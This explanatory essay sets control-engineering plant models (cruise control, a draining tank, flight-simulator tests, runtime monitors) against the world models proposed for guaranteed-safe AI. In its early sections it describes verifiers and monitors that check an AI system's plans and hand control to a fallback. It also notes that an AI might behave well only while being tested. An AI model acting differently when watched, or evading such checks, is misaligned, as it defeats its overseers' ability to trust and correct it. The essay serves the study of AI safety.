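# Physical laws as the basis of trusted plant models, and what AI world models have in their place

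## What a safety proof takes from its model

In control engineering, a plant model is a set of equations that describes how a machine or industrial process responds to commands and outside influences. Engineers use such models to prove, before the equipment is used, that an automatic controller will keep it within safe limits. The equations rest on physical laws such as the conservation of energy and momentum, on measured constants, and on extensive comparison with real equipment. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has argued that developers of advanced AI systems should supply the same kind of proof. These systems can affect markets, hospitals and people's decisions as well as machinery, and it is an open question whether any mathematical description of those effects can support a proof as well as the equations for a car can.

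### A cruise control and its equation

Cruise control is a convenient example because the whole problem can be written on one line. According to Caltech's *Cruise control*, the device went on sale in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial. It senses the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and speeds the car up or slows it down. Engineers call the car the plant, the physical system that a controller acts on. The controller is the rule that turns a speed reading into a command to the engine. A disturbance is any influence the controller does not choose, such as a hill or a headwind. A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour is acceptable. In a University of Western Ontario tutorial, for instance, the car must reach 10 metres per second in under five seconds and overshoot that speed by no more than 10%.

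The plant model starts from a balance of forces. python-control's *Cruise control*, part of the documentation of a software library, sets the force at the wheels against a disturbance force that combines gravity, friction and air drag. The Western Ontario tutorial simplifies further. It ignores the inertia of the wheels and takes friction to be proportional to speed. With a term added for hills and wind, this gives

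m · dv/dt = u − b·v + d

where v is the speed, m the mass of the car, u the force from the engine (negative when the car brakes), b a friction coefficient and d the push from slope and wind. On a flat, still road the speed settles where u = b·v. The tutorial's figure of 10 metres per second for 500 newtons of force therefore fixes b at 50. The University of Alberta's *Example*, a version of the same exercise, draws the car and the controller as separate blocks, so a designer can try four different methods of building the controller against one unchanged plant.

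Suppose the car has a mass of 1,000 kg, the controller applies a force u = 500 · (10 − v), and the safety specification requires the speed to stay at or below 11 metres per second. Assume also that the push d never exceeds 1,000 newtons, roughly the pull of gravity on this car on a slope of just under six degrees. A car that starts below 11 can pass 11 only if at some moment it is travelling at exactly 11 and is not slowing down. At that speed the controller contributes −500 newtons, friction contributes −550, and the worst disturbance adds 1,000. The total is −50 newtons, so the car slows down and can never pass 11. This argument covers every sequence of hills and gusts within the bound, and no amount of test driving could cover them all.

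The safety guarantee also depends on everything that went into the equation. If the true friction coefficient is 25 and not 50, the car reaches about 11.4 metres per second on the same hill. If the driver attaches a trailer that doubles the mass, the force from the hill doubles and the car reaches about 12.7 metres per second. In both cases the theorem is still true of the equation, but the equation does not accurately describe the car.

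Feedback makes some of these errors much less harmful. Peet's *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides on control systems, uses a model in which a car's speed is ten times its throttle setting, so a driver who wants 50 mph sets the throttle to 5 and leaves it there. If the true factor is 11 and the road runs downhill by one degree, the car does 60.5 mph. A controller that keeps measuring the speed and correcting it brings the car close to 50 despite both errors (about 49.6 mph, by the same formulas, if each mph of error moves the throttle setting by ten). An engineer can therefore tolerate a rough model in many places, but still relies on it for the direction and size of the throttle's effect on speed.

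*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in physical settings, states that formal guarantees for programs in general are precise but hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system. A verified program can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong, as with a faulty speedometer, or when an action's effect differs from the modelled one, as with wet brakes. The specification can also be wrong, since a car that hits a pedestrian at 9 metres per second meets the specification above.

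### The same scheme for AI

The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposed a family of approaches, called guaranteed-safe AI, that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A plant model is a world model in which the outside world consists of a single machine and whatever acts on it.

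*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes its standard of safety from older branches of engineering. Co-author Nora Ammann said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now put the chance of collapse under a stated load below one in a million. AI developers mostly rely on tests, and Ammann gave two reasons why tests alone cannot provide that level of assurance. An AI system might behave well only while someone is testing it, and a powerful system may change the world enough to create conditions that no test covered.

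Together, the three components check an AI system's actions before they are carried out. The system, which can be of any kind, even one whose workings nobody understands, proposes an action or a plan. The verifier uses the world model to work out what the plan would lead to and compares the result with the specification. If the chance of a violation is below an agreed threshold, the plan goes ahead. A monitor then keeps comparing observations with the model's predictions, and hands control to a more cautious backup system if the two diverge. The interviewer Nathan Labenz suggested that for a self-driving car, the world model could be Newtonian mechanics applied to the objects around the car, and the specification could cap the forces on passengers and on anything the car might touch. If the neural network proposed a turn that would exceed the cap, the car would slow down or pull over.

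A safety proof needs a world model to guarantee outcomes as well as outputs. An output is something the AI system itself produces, such as a line of code, a message or a throttle command. A programmer can state and prove that a controller never commands more than 600 newtons by looking at the controller alone. But to prove that the car stays below 11 metres per second, the programmer also needs the plant model, because nothing in the controller's code corresponds to the car's actual speed. Similarly, "no patient dies of a drug that the system recommended" becomes a mathematical statement only once a model has variables for patients, drugs and deaths, and rules that connect them to the recommendation. Ammann accordingly described the safety specification as written in the language of the world model, which means that it cannot forbid a harm the model cannot represent.

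How much such a model would have to contain depends on the use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a British government research programme, lists possible early demonstrations, including balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and steering the radio beams of mobile networks. Radio beams obey Maxwell's equations, but a model of a supply chain would have to account for what buyers, suppliers and customs officers decide to do.

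### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their ranking refers to causal models and sound abstractions. A causal model describes how a system would change if someone acted on part of it, as well as which things tend to occur together. A sound abstraction omits detail but still allows everything the real system can do.

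| Level | World model | What a guarantee about outcomes would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Nothing that anyone can state |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | The accuracy of a simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which researchers test by checking how much weight it gives to models that scientists have already built | The learning method, and agreement with existing science |
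| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | The experts' knowledge of each mechanism |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The physical laws |
| 5 | No particular model; the specification holds in all possible worlds | Logic and mathematics |

The three-part definition excludes level 0, because a verifier without a world model has nothing to check outcomes against. Levels 1 to 4 all include a world model, with increasing assurance. In the interview, Ammann listed three kinds of model that roughly match levels 2, 3 and 4: a model learned from data but required to agree with the best scientific theories, a model divided into parts that different experts can check, and a sound abstraction of physics, which Ammann thought perhaps feasible for computer hardware. A level 1 simulator technically meets the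 definition, but nobody can tell how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, a weakness Ammann found in black boxes generally. Ammann also expected builders to mix levels, making each part of a model as rigorous as that part allows.

Level 5, the highest level, suits few claims about outcomes. A programmer can prove that a program halts within a fixed time and a fixed amount of memory whatever input it receives. Nobody can prove in this way that a drug is harmless, because there are possible worlds in which human bodies work differently and the drug kills. For outcomes in the world, the strongest guarantees come from levels 3 and 4. These differ considerably, because trust at level 4 comes from physics, while trust at level 3 comes from the experts and is worth as much as the science behind their judgement.

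### The other meaning of "world model"

Most recent writing about world models concerns a different kind of model. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* describes a system that learns how an environment behaves from images, video, sound, sensor recordings and records of actions, in order to predict the results of actions. Learned video simulators and playable game worlds are examples. In the textbook usage that *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports, this kind of model is the simulator inside the agent that the agent plans with, whereas the world model in guaranteed-safe AI is outside the agent and is part of the check on it. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, pointed out in the podcast that a complete system may contain both.

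A learned simulator is good if its predictions are usually close, but a proof also has to cover rare cases and cases that arise only because the AI system has intervened. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can turn into unsafe decisions and then persist when the model updates. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. A safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse during a drive, which is a question about causes.

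Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* replaces the neural network with a program that people can read and check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and also build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. If these efforts succeed, learned models would rise above level 1.

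### An argument for staying close to physics

The tension between the engineering record and the ambition of guaranteed-safe AI can be stated as a five-step argument.

1. A proof about outcomes holds only as far as its world model does. The trailer on the hill shows why: a flawless derivation from the wrong equation protects nobody.

2. Plant models earn their trust through physical law, identification and validation. Conservation laws supply the form of the equations, identification estimates constants such as b from measured inputs and outputs, and validation compares the finished model with the real system over a known range of conditions. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, counts differential equations among the deterministic models that made the industrial revolution possible.

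3. Models of economies, institutions and human responses have no comparable basis. No known law fixes how a bank's customers will react to a rumour in the way that conservation of momentum fixes how a car reacts to a push, and people may change their behaviour once they learn how a system treats them.

4. Neither learning nor cautious bounding supplies a substitute. A model fitted to past data may fail once an AI system starts to act on the world that produced the data, and a model that allows for everything people might do may be so permissive that no useful plan passes the check.

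5. Engineers must therefore confine guarantees to physics-dominated domains, where the outcomes that matter for safety depend mainly on physical dynamics and not on people's choices. The frequency of a power grid over the next second belongs to such a domain. The demand for electricity ten winters from now does not.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept the first step. In the 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann agreed that the guarantees concern a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Ammann disputed the fourth step, arguing that an inexact model can still be safe to rely on, provided it errs toward including too many possibilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and declined an offer of co-authorship, replied that the approach suits well-understood closed domains and called the hope for useful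 bounds of this kind "risible".

Two of the authors, Ammann and Goldhaber, differ over how widely the method can be applied. Ammann said in the podcast that it is not a way to build a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber would add "not yet", and hopes to start with physical infrastructure and software and eventually extend the method to the messier parts of human life.

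## From conservation law to a usable model of a machine

The case for keeping guarantees close to physics depends on the claim that physical law and measurement together make a plant model trustworthy. A water tank is a simple enough example to follow from the first equation to the finished proof. The tank has straight walls 1.5 m high, a horizontal cross-section of area A = 2 m² and a bottom outlet of area a = 0.01 m². Water enters through a valve at a rate q between 0 and 0.03 m³/s (30 litres a second). The safety specification is that the water never reaches the rim.

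### A balance of water

Water enters only through the valve and leaves only through the outlet, so the volume in the tank changes by the difference between the two flows. With h for the depth of the water, the volume is A·h, and

A · dh/dt = inflow − outflow

Under this conservation law, the quantity of water in the tank changes only by what flows in or out. The equation is exact for any incompressible liquid in a tank without leaks, whether clean water, dirty water or milk. However, the engineer cannot use it to predict anything without knowing how large the outflow is.

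Conservation of energy gives most of the answer. When a small mass m of water leaves through the outlet, the effect on the tank is the same as removing that mass from the surface, a height h above the outlet. The tank loses potential energy m·g·h, and the jet carries kinetic energy ½·m·v². Setting the two equal gives v = √(2gh), known as Torricelli's law. For h = 1.5 m, the jet leaves at about 5.4 m/s.

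This derivation ignores friction and treats the water surface as stationary. An engineer can calculate the error that some of these idealisations introduce. *The Paradox of the Recoil Force Acting on a Leaking Water Tank* (2024) corrects for the falling surface with a factor of 1/√(1 − α²), where α is the speed of the surface divided by the speed of the jet. In the draining tank, α is about 0.005, the ratio of the two areas, so the correction is roughly one part in 80,000.

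The shape of the jet matters far more. Water approaches the hole from all sides and cannot turn sharply at the edge, so the jet goes on narrowing after it has left the tank. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Basic Concepts Related to Flowing Water and Measurement*, an American government manual, gives the area of the narrowed jet as about six-tenths of the area of the hole. *Theoretical reconstruction of Galileo's two-bucket experiment* (2018) quotes a theoretical value of π/(π + 2), or 0.611, and multiplies it by a second coefficient for friction inside the liquid. Engineers combine both effects in a single discharge coefficient C, the actual outflow divided by the ideal one. The plant model is then

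A · dh/dt = q − C·a·√(2gh)

Some parts of this equation are more certain than others. The balance is exact under its two conditions. The square root follows from energy conservation, but only for an idealised flow. C is a correction that must be measured, and it turns the idealised formula into a constitutive relation, an empirical rule for how a particular material or device behaves. Fabusola and Simon call C a "fudge factor" in *Inferring the shape of a solid inside a draining tank* (2024). Most engineering models similarly combine well-established laws with empirical rules. *Data-driven computational mechanics* (2015) describes conservation laws as "uncertainty-free" and the laws for materials as "empirical and uncertain".

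### Measuring the outlet

The engineer now has to estimate C from measurements, a step called system identification. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes it as the link between practical applications and the mathematics of control theory. For the tank, the input is the inflow, the output is the level, and C is the only unknown.

Suppose an engineer holds the inflow constant until the level stops changing, records the level, and repeats this at five valve settings. When the level is steady, the outflow equals the inflow, so each reading gives a value of C. The readings here are invented for illustration.

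| Inflow (litres/s) | Steady level (m) | C from this reading alone | Residual after the fit (litres/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.28 | 0.597 | −0.05 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.606 | +0.19 |
| 22 | 0.70 | 0.594 | −0.21 |
| 26 | 0.95 | 0.602 | +0.12 |
| 30 | 1.28 | 0.599 | −0.04 |

The least-squares value of C minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If x is the ideal outflow a·√(2gh), this value is the sum of x·q over all readings divided by the sum of x², which comes to 0.599. The engineer can also use readings taken while the level is changing by replacing q in the formula with the outflow given by the mass balance, q − A·dh/dt.

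The residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted outflow, show whether the form of the equation is right. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, recommend checking whether the residuals are still related to the input. In the table, the residuals alternate in sign and do not grow in size with the inflow, so nothing suggests a missing term. If the outflow had been proportional to the depth instead of its square root, the third column would have risen by almost half from the first row to the last.

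A standard calculation from the scatter of the five readings gives a 95% interval for C of about 0.594 to 0.605. The engineer should report a wider interval, because a flow meter that always reads 4% high shifts every estimate of C by 4% without showing up in the residuals. Allowing for a 4% error in either direction widens the interval to 0.57 to 0.63. Schoukens and Ljung warn more generally that calculated uncertainty bounds understate the real variation when the form of the model is slightly wrong.

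Fabusola and Simon did all this with a real plastic tank, 28.6 cm tall, with a 2 mm hole drilled in its side. They calibrated the model on one draining run, and it then predicted the level in a second run with an average error of 0.28 cm, only slightly more than the 0.26 cm on the calibration run. The level depends only on the ratio of C to the tank's cross-section, so a draining run cannot determine the two separately, and they also measured the tank with a tape. They left out the last three readings of the calibration run because surface tension had stopped the flow while some water still stood above the hole, a case Torricelli's law does not cover.

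### The proof and the blocked outlet

The safety proof takes the same form as the one for the cruise control. Water that starts below the rim, which is at 1.5 m, can reach it only if the level is not falling when it gets there. At that depth the outflow is C × 0.05425 m³/s, which exceeds the largest inflow of 0.03 m³/s whenever C is above about 0.553. The lowest C in the engineer's interval is 0.57, which gives an outflow of 0.0309 m³/s. Even then, the level at the rim would be falling by about half a millimetre a second, so the water never reaches the rim.

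The argument holds for any cross-section A, because a wider tank fills more slowly but stops at the same depth. It also holds if the coefficient C drifts with temperature or wear, as long as C stays within the interval. With the valve fully open, the level would settle at 1.41 m if C is 0.57 and at 1.16 m if C is 0.63.

If debris partly blocks the outlet and C drops to 0.5, the level with the valve fully open would settle at about 1.83 m. The walls are only 1.5 m high, so the tank would overflow. Starting from 1.27 m, the settled level for C = 0.6, it would do so about two minutes after the blockage. The mass balance still holds exactly and only the measured coefficient is wrong, so the engineer knows to inspect the outlet. A drain test with the valve shut would reveal the problem, because the blocked tank takes 111 seconds to drain from 1.5 m to a quarter of that depth, compared with 88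 to 97 seconds for the clear tank.

### What the law saves the engineer from measuring

Without any physics, the engineer would have to allow for an outflow that depends arbitrarily on the level, the recent inflow and anything else on record. The equation reduces all of this to one unknown number. By Ljung's formula, a model with d constants fitted to N readings has an expected squared error on new data about (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times its error on those readings. With 100 readings, the error on new data is about 2% larger if the model has one constant, and three times as large if it has fifty. Ljung concludes that it is worth using physical insight to shrink the set of candidate models as far as possible.

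Each remaining quantity has its own meaning, so the engineer can measure it separately, without running the machine. A tape measure gives A and callipers give a. For standard openings, C can come from a published table, although the Bureau of Reclamation's *Submerged Orifices* requires, among other conditions, that the upstream edges be straight, sharp and smooth. Other openings need calibration tests.

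The most valuable saving is not having to try every situation. The five readings were taken with the valve held still, but the proof covers any pattern of opening and shutting it, because the water balance holds at every instant, however the valve moves. The equation can also be adapted to a change in the tank. Fabusola and Simon sank a glass bottle in theirs, subtracted the bottle's unknown cross-section from the tank's in the equation, and kept the calibrated coefficient. They then estimated the bottle's radius to within about 10% from the falling water level alone.

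This freedom is greater for some parts of the model than for others. The highest steady reading in the table was at 1.28 m, but the proof depends on the outflow at 1.5 m. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) considers models like this one, in which less reliable parts are embedded in reliable theory. It allows extrapolation provided that engineers use the less reliable parts only within the range where they have calibrated and tested them. To follow that rule, an engineer would fill the tank to the rim with the outlet closed, then open the outlet and check C as the level falls.

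A single coefficient is also an unusually easy case. For many materials the constitutive relation is a whole function, and tests cover only part of it. In *Constitutive-Set Mechanics*, Lone, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) keep every material law that satisfies the physical constraints and agrees with the measurements, then compute the worst result these laws allow. For a membrane whose material had been tested under only one kind of loading at a time, the worst admissible law gave an energy more than four times the reference value. In another example, a composite shell, only four of the 226 ways the material law could vary affected the structure. The equations of mechanics can therefore leave a great deal undetermined, but engineers can also use them to identify which measurements matter.

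### An energy balance

Energy conservation can support a guarantee with even less measurement. In the cruise control model, the car obeys m·dv/dt = u − b·v + d. Multiplying both sides by the speed v gives

d/dt (½·m·v²) = (u + d)·v − b·v²

The left side is the rate at which the car gains kinetic energy. The first term on the right is the power that the engine, the slope and the wind deliver, and the second is the power lost to friction. Since b·v² is never negative, the car cannot gain more energy than it receives. A 1,000 kg car that starts from rest and receives 50,000 joules cannot exceed 10 metres per second, however the driver times the throttle. This bound requires only that friction never pushes the car along, so it still holds when the friction coefficient is halved, a change that invalidated the earlier speed guarantee.

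Control engineers call this property passivity: a system cannot release more energy than it has received, apart from what it held at the start. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, states the general condition with a storage function V, which depends on the state of the system and is never negative, and a supply rate s:

V(later) − V(earlier) ≤ the total of s over the time between

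In an electrical circuit, V is the energy stored in the capacitors and inductors, s is voltage times current at the terminals, and the difference between the two sides of the inequality is the heat given off by the resistors. An engineer can be sure the inequality holds without knowing the exact component values, as long as they are all positive.

*Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems* (2024) describes a way to write such models with separate terms for how energy is stored, dissipated and routed between components. Engineers can then learn the details from data while keeping the energy balance. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (Moradi, Beintema and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks for these terms but restricts their mathematical form so that the model satisfies the passivity inequality whatever parameter values training produces.

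How tight a passivity bound is depends on what counts as stored energy. *On Energy Conversion in Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2021) defines the available storage as the most energy that anyone could extract from a system in its present state. For a car with its engine off on level ground, that is its kinetic energy. If the fuel counts as part of the system, 40 litres of petrol add roughly 1.3 billion joules, and the bound on the car's speed rises to about 1,600 metres per second, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

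### First-principles, grey-box and black-box models

Schoukens and Ljung arrange models by how much physical knowledge goes into them, on a scale from "snow-white" to "pit-black". The first-principles model is at the white end, where the engineer knows every equation and constant beforehand. Building one takes a lot of work and involves no system identification. A grey-box model keeps the physical equations and estimates some constants from data, as the tank model does with C. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) uses the term more broadly, for any model that combines data with another source of information, but notes that some authors reserve it for fitting constants in first-principles equations. A black-box model is a flexible function, such as a neural network, that the engineer fits only to the recorded inputs and outputs.

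Schoukens and Ljung compare these approaches on a laboratory system at Uppsala University, in which a pump feeds an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The inputs were sometimes large enough to make the tanks overflow. A physical model in which each tank's outflow depends on the square root of its water level, with a cap on that level, had an error of 5.93% when it simulated a test record from the pump signal. Adding two terms for friction losses reduced the error to 1.78%. A black-box model had an error of 4.62%, lower than that of the first physical model, so physical equations do not guarantee a better fit than curve-fitting.

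The same black-box model had an error of only 0.057% when it predicted one step ahead. Each step was only four seconds long, and the model could use the latest measured levels each time, so it had little left to predict. A safety proof has to cover the level indefinitely, without new measurements to correct it, so the simulation error is the better measure for that purpose.

The 1.78% also needs a caveat, because the friction terms improved the fit far more than friction in this system could explain. Fitting had adjusted them to compensate for other faults in the model. A constant fitted in this way no longer measures friction, so an engineer cannot check it with a separate experiment and has no reason to expect it to hold for another pair of tanks.

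Black-box models are most likely to fail outside the range of their data. Schoukens and Ljung fitted one to records of a vibrating system with a nonlinear spring, then tested it on a new record whose input had nearly the same peak size and frequency content. The motion reached positions and speeds that the fitting data had not covered, and the errors there were much larger. They advise against any extrapolation unless physical insight supplies the shape of the missing part. For the tank, the square root supplies that shape between the highest reading and the rim. A black-box model fitted to the same five readings could bend either way above 1.28 m and still fit those readings equally well.

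### Who sets the inflow

The proof also assumes that q never exceeds 0.03 m³/s, which leaves little margin. If C is 0.57 and the valve passes 0.031 m³/s, the equilibrium level is just above 1.5 m, so the tank overflows.

The support for this premise depends on the plumbing. If the supply pipe cannot carry more than 0.03 even with the valve fully open, the limit is physical, and the engineer can measure it just as well as the outlet. But if the pipe can carry 0.05 and the operator must follow a written procedure and open the valve only part of the way, the bound is an assumption about a person, who may misread the gauge or be in a hurry. At an inflow of 0.05 and with a clear outlet, the water rises from a depth of 1 m to the rim in less than a minute. The mass balance predicts that rise accurately, but not how far the operator will open the valve. An engineer can fit a narrower pipe so that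 the proof does not depend on the operator.

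## What testing and design add to physical law

Much of what makes a plant model trustworthy is work on the machine or on the evidence, and physical law cannot replace it. Fitting a narrower pipe, for example, changes the tank but not the equations. The tank with the blocked outlet overflowed even though mass and energy were conserved throughout.

### Solving the equations and checking them

Verification is the check that a calculation solves the equations correctly. Validation is the check that the equations describe the machine.

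For a drain test from 1.5 m to a quarter of that depth, the equation gives 92 seconds with C = 0.6. A program that updates the level only every 30 seconds gives about 83, because it keeps using the faster outflow from the start of each interval. A programmer can find this error without going to the tank, by comparing the program with the exact formula. If debris has partly blocked the outlet, even a program that solves the equation exactly gives the wrong time, and only the test at the tank reveals the error.

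A formal proof verifies a model very thoroughly but does not validate it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of an engineer who proves a model of a bouncing ball safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and then renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car". The proof still succeeds, but the model still describes a ball, so the proof is not evidence that any car is safe.

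Validation needs data not used in the fitting, since a model with enough adjustable constants can match almost any record it is fitted to. Fabusola and Simon used such data when they predicted a second draining run. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with the real system. If fresh readings from the 1.5 m tank agreed with its model, the domain might cover clean water, a clear outlet and levels up to 1.28 m, but it would not cover a blocked outlet, however good the theory was.

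### The tests for a flight simulator

Pilots practise emergencies in full flight simulators, in which a mathematical model of the aircraft controls the instruments, the cabin's motion and the view outside. The FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, which contains the American aviation regulator's rules for these simulators, grades them from A to D and lists tests in which they must match data from the real aircraft.

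| What the test compares | Permitted difference | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the tightest turn on the ground | 0.9 m or 20% | B, C, D |
| Rate of turn for a given nosewheel angle | 10% or 2 degrees a second | B, C, D |
| Swing of a flight control after a push (one accepted method) | 10% for the first period measured, 20% for the next, 30% for the one after | C, D |
| Delay of motion and instruments behind the aircraft's own response | 100 milliseconds | C, D |
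| Delay of the outside view | 120 milliseconds | C, D |
| Cockpit noise in cruise | 5 decibels in each narrow band of pitch, with small exceptions | D |

The FAA allows tolerances because both modelling and reference data are often inexact. Where a test has two limits, the looser one normally applies. A 20% tolerance on a turn radius of 20 m allows an error of 4 m. That error is acceptable for training a pilot, but far too large for proving that an automatic taxiing system clears a parked aircraft by 2 m. A model is always validated for a particular use, and a new use may need tighter limits.

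The rules also forbid builders from making the model correct only at the test points. A table of flight recordings would pass every test but be useless for any manoeuvre in between. Trusting a simulator between test points requires a reason to think the aircraft does nothing surprising there. The equations of motion provide much of that reason, so passing the tests is also evidence that the simulator is accurate between them.

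Newton's laws apply at a bank angle of 80 degrees as they do at 10, but the measured relations for lift and drag can change completely once the airflow separates from the wing. Training in recovery from extreme attitudes, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees, must therefore stay within the range that the validation data support. A different engine may also require additional tests.

### Models that predict a set of behaviours

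A simulator predicts one curve, and the regulator puts a tolerance around it. For a safety proof, the tolerance has to be inside the model, so that the model predicts a set of behaviours and the proof covers them all. Conformance is the check that every measured behaviour lies within the predicted set. At each moment k,

outputs of the real system at k ⊆ outputs the model allows at k

If this held for everything the real system can do, any limit that the model never exceeds would hold for the system as well.

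*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a car brake. The researchers recorded eight braking runs from the equivalent of 100 km/h, all with the same commanded pressure. The runs differed in temperature and in whether the disc had been wet or had corroded. A conventional model with a single set of constants could not describe them all well. Fitted to six runs together, its squared error in pressure was roughly eight to sixteen times that of models fitted to each run separately. The researchers then added an uncertain amount to each of six terms in the equations, and used a computer to choose ranges that kept the predicted set as small as possible while enclosing all six runs. The set also enclosed the two runs they had held back.

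The two held-back runs were not a severe test, because both used a dry disc at temperatures that the other six runs covered. More generally, engineers can check conformance with a finite number of samples but cannot prove it, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states.

What they can have is a statistical bound. Suppose engineers fit p constants to n runs, and the next run is exchangeable with those n, meaning that it could equally well have come at any place in the series. Lützow and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the expected probability that the predicted set encloses the new run is at least

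1 − p/(n + 1)

For the six ranges alone, six runs give a bound of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A bound of 99% takes 599 runs, and the one-in-a-million standard that Ammann quoted for bridges would take about six million. Lützow and colleagues say that their eight runs only demonstrate the workflow. Nobody will run six million brake tests for each design, so confidence at that level has to come partly from something other than counting runs.

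Exchangeability fails when somebody changes the system. When the researchers doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure rose faster and left the predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run. They then widened the set to include the new recording. Before such recordings exist, an engineer can only add a margin by judgement, with no statistical guarantee. Debris in the tank's outlet is the same kind of change, but it happens without notice.

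Physics also helped narrow the predictions in the brake study. When the researchers replaced the physical equations for the hydraulics with a small neural network, they could still make the predicted set enclose every recording, but the set was wider. A black-box model can therefore be conformant, but it leaves less room for a useful controller.

Conformance also comes in different strengths. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares them on a recording of a pendulum. Reachset conformance, the version described above, requires each measured angle to lie in the interval predicted for that moment. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to match the whole recording. Reachset conformance is enough for the specification that water never reaches the rim, but not for "the level never stays above 1.4 m for more than a minute", because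 intervals for separate moments do not show how the level changes from one moment to the next.

### Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

Outlets tend to block after testing ends. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on a monitor to detect such changes, and *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving one from a verified model.

Their worked example is also a water tank. The controller chooses a net flow f, the level x changes at the rate f, and the controller chooses again within at most ε seconds. If the maximum level is m, a flow of no more than (m − x)/ε cannot overfill the tank before the next choice. A theorem prover establishes this once, for all levels and flows. ModelPlex then uses the model and further proof steps to derive a formula that a computer can evaluate from sensor readings in every cycle. For the tank, the formula requires that the flow was within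 its limits, that no more than ε seconds passed, and that

new level = old level + f · (time passed)

As long as the formula holds, the safety proof applies to the actual run. When the formula fails, a simple fallback controller takes over. An alarm on the safety limit itself would be useless because it would sound only after the tank had overflowed.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the monitor replaced the command with one to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the tank received an extra inflow of 0.05 a second that the model did not include. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed it, because the commands during that period were permissible. The monitor for the full model detected at 14 seconds that the level had not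 followed the equation, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

Such a monitor can also expose a model that was wrong from the start. The ball in Platzer's proof loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball, which loses some, violates that model's monitor.

With a sensor accurate to a few millimetres, this method would detect the tank's blocked outlet within ten seconds. When the level is 1.27 m and the valve is fully open, it can rise by at most 8 mm in that time if C is within the engineer's interval, but it rises by 25 mm if C = 0.5. The controller could shut the valve almost two minutes before the tank would overflow.

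This rescue assumes, among other things, that the valve closes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats a departure from the model as recoverable if the fallback steps in when the departure begins, but a sensor that reports every ten seconds may reveal it late. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require a bound on how far the real system can stray from the model, and say that no guarantee is possible without one. For the tank, the water balance supplies this bound. Even if the outlet closes completely, an inflow of 0.03 m³/s into a cross-section of 2 m² cannot raise the level by more than 15 mm a second, so water at 1.27 m needs at least 15 seconds to reach the rim.

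### Room for what the model leaves out

Not every departure from a model is a fault. The cruise control equation assumes the engine delivers the commanded force at once, but real engines take time to respond. Engineers often leave such effects out of the model and design the controller to tolerate them. A stability margin measures how much the controller can tolerate before the speed starts to oscillate with growing amplitude.

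For a controller u = K · (10 − v), the standard calculation first finds the frequency at which the feedback neither amplifies nor weakens a disturbance on its way round the loop:

ω = √(K² − b²)/m

The longest delay the loop can tolerate is then

(π − arctan(mω/b))/ω

With K = 500, b = 50 and m = 1,000, the controller can tolerate a delay of about 3.4 seconds. Raising K to 5,000 holds the speed more exactly but reduces the tolerable delay to about 0.3 seconds. If the real engine takes half a second to respond, only the controller with K = 500 remains stable. The original equation does not show this problem, because in it the car is stable however large K is.

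The engineer can use this result without a model of the throttle, the fuel supply or the gearbox, as long as a few measurements on the car show that their combined effect is no worse than a delay of 3.4 seconds.

### Making the object fit the model

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that laws give rise to regular behaviour only through stable arrangements of parts like these, shielded from outside influences. She calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine". The planets form a natural one, but people have to build most of the others. Cartwright takes from Otto Neurath the example of a banknote that the wind carries across a city square. The banknote belongs to no such machine, and no physicist can predict where it will land.

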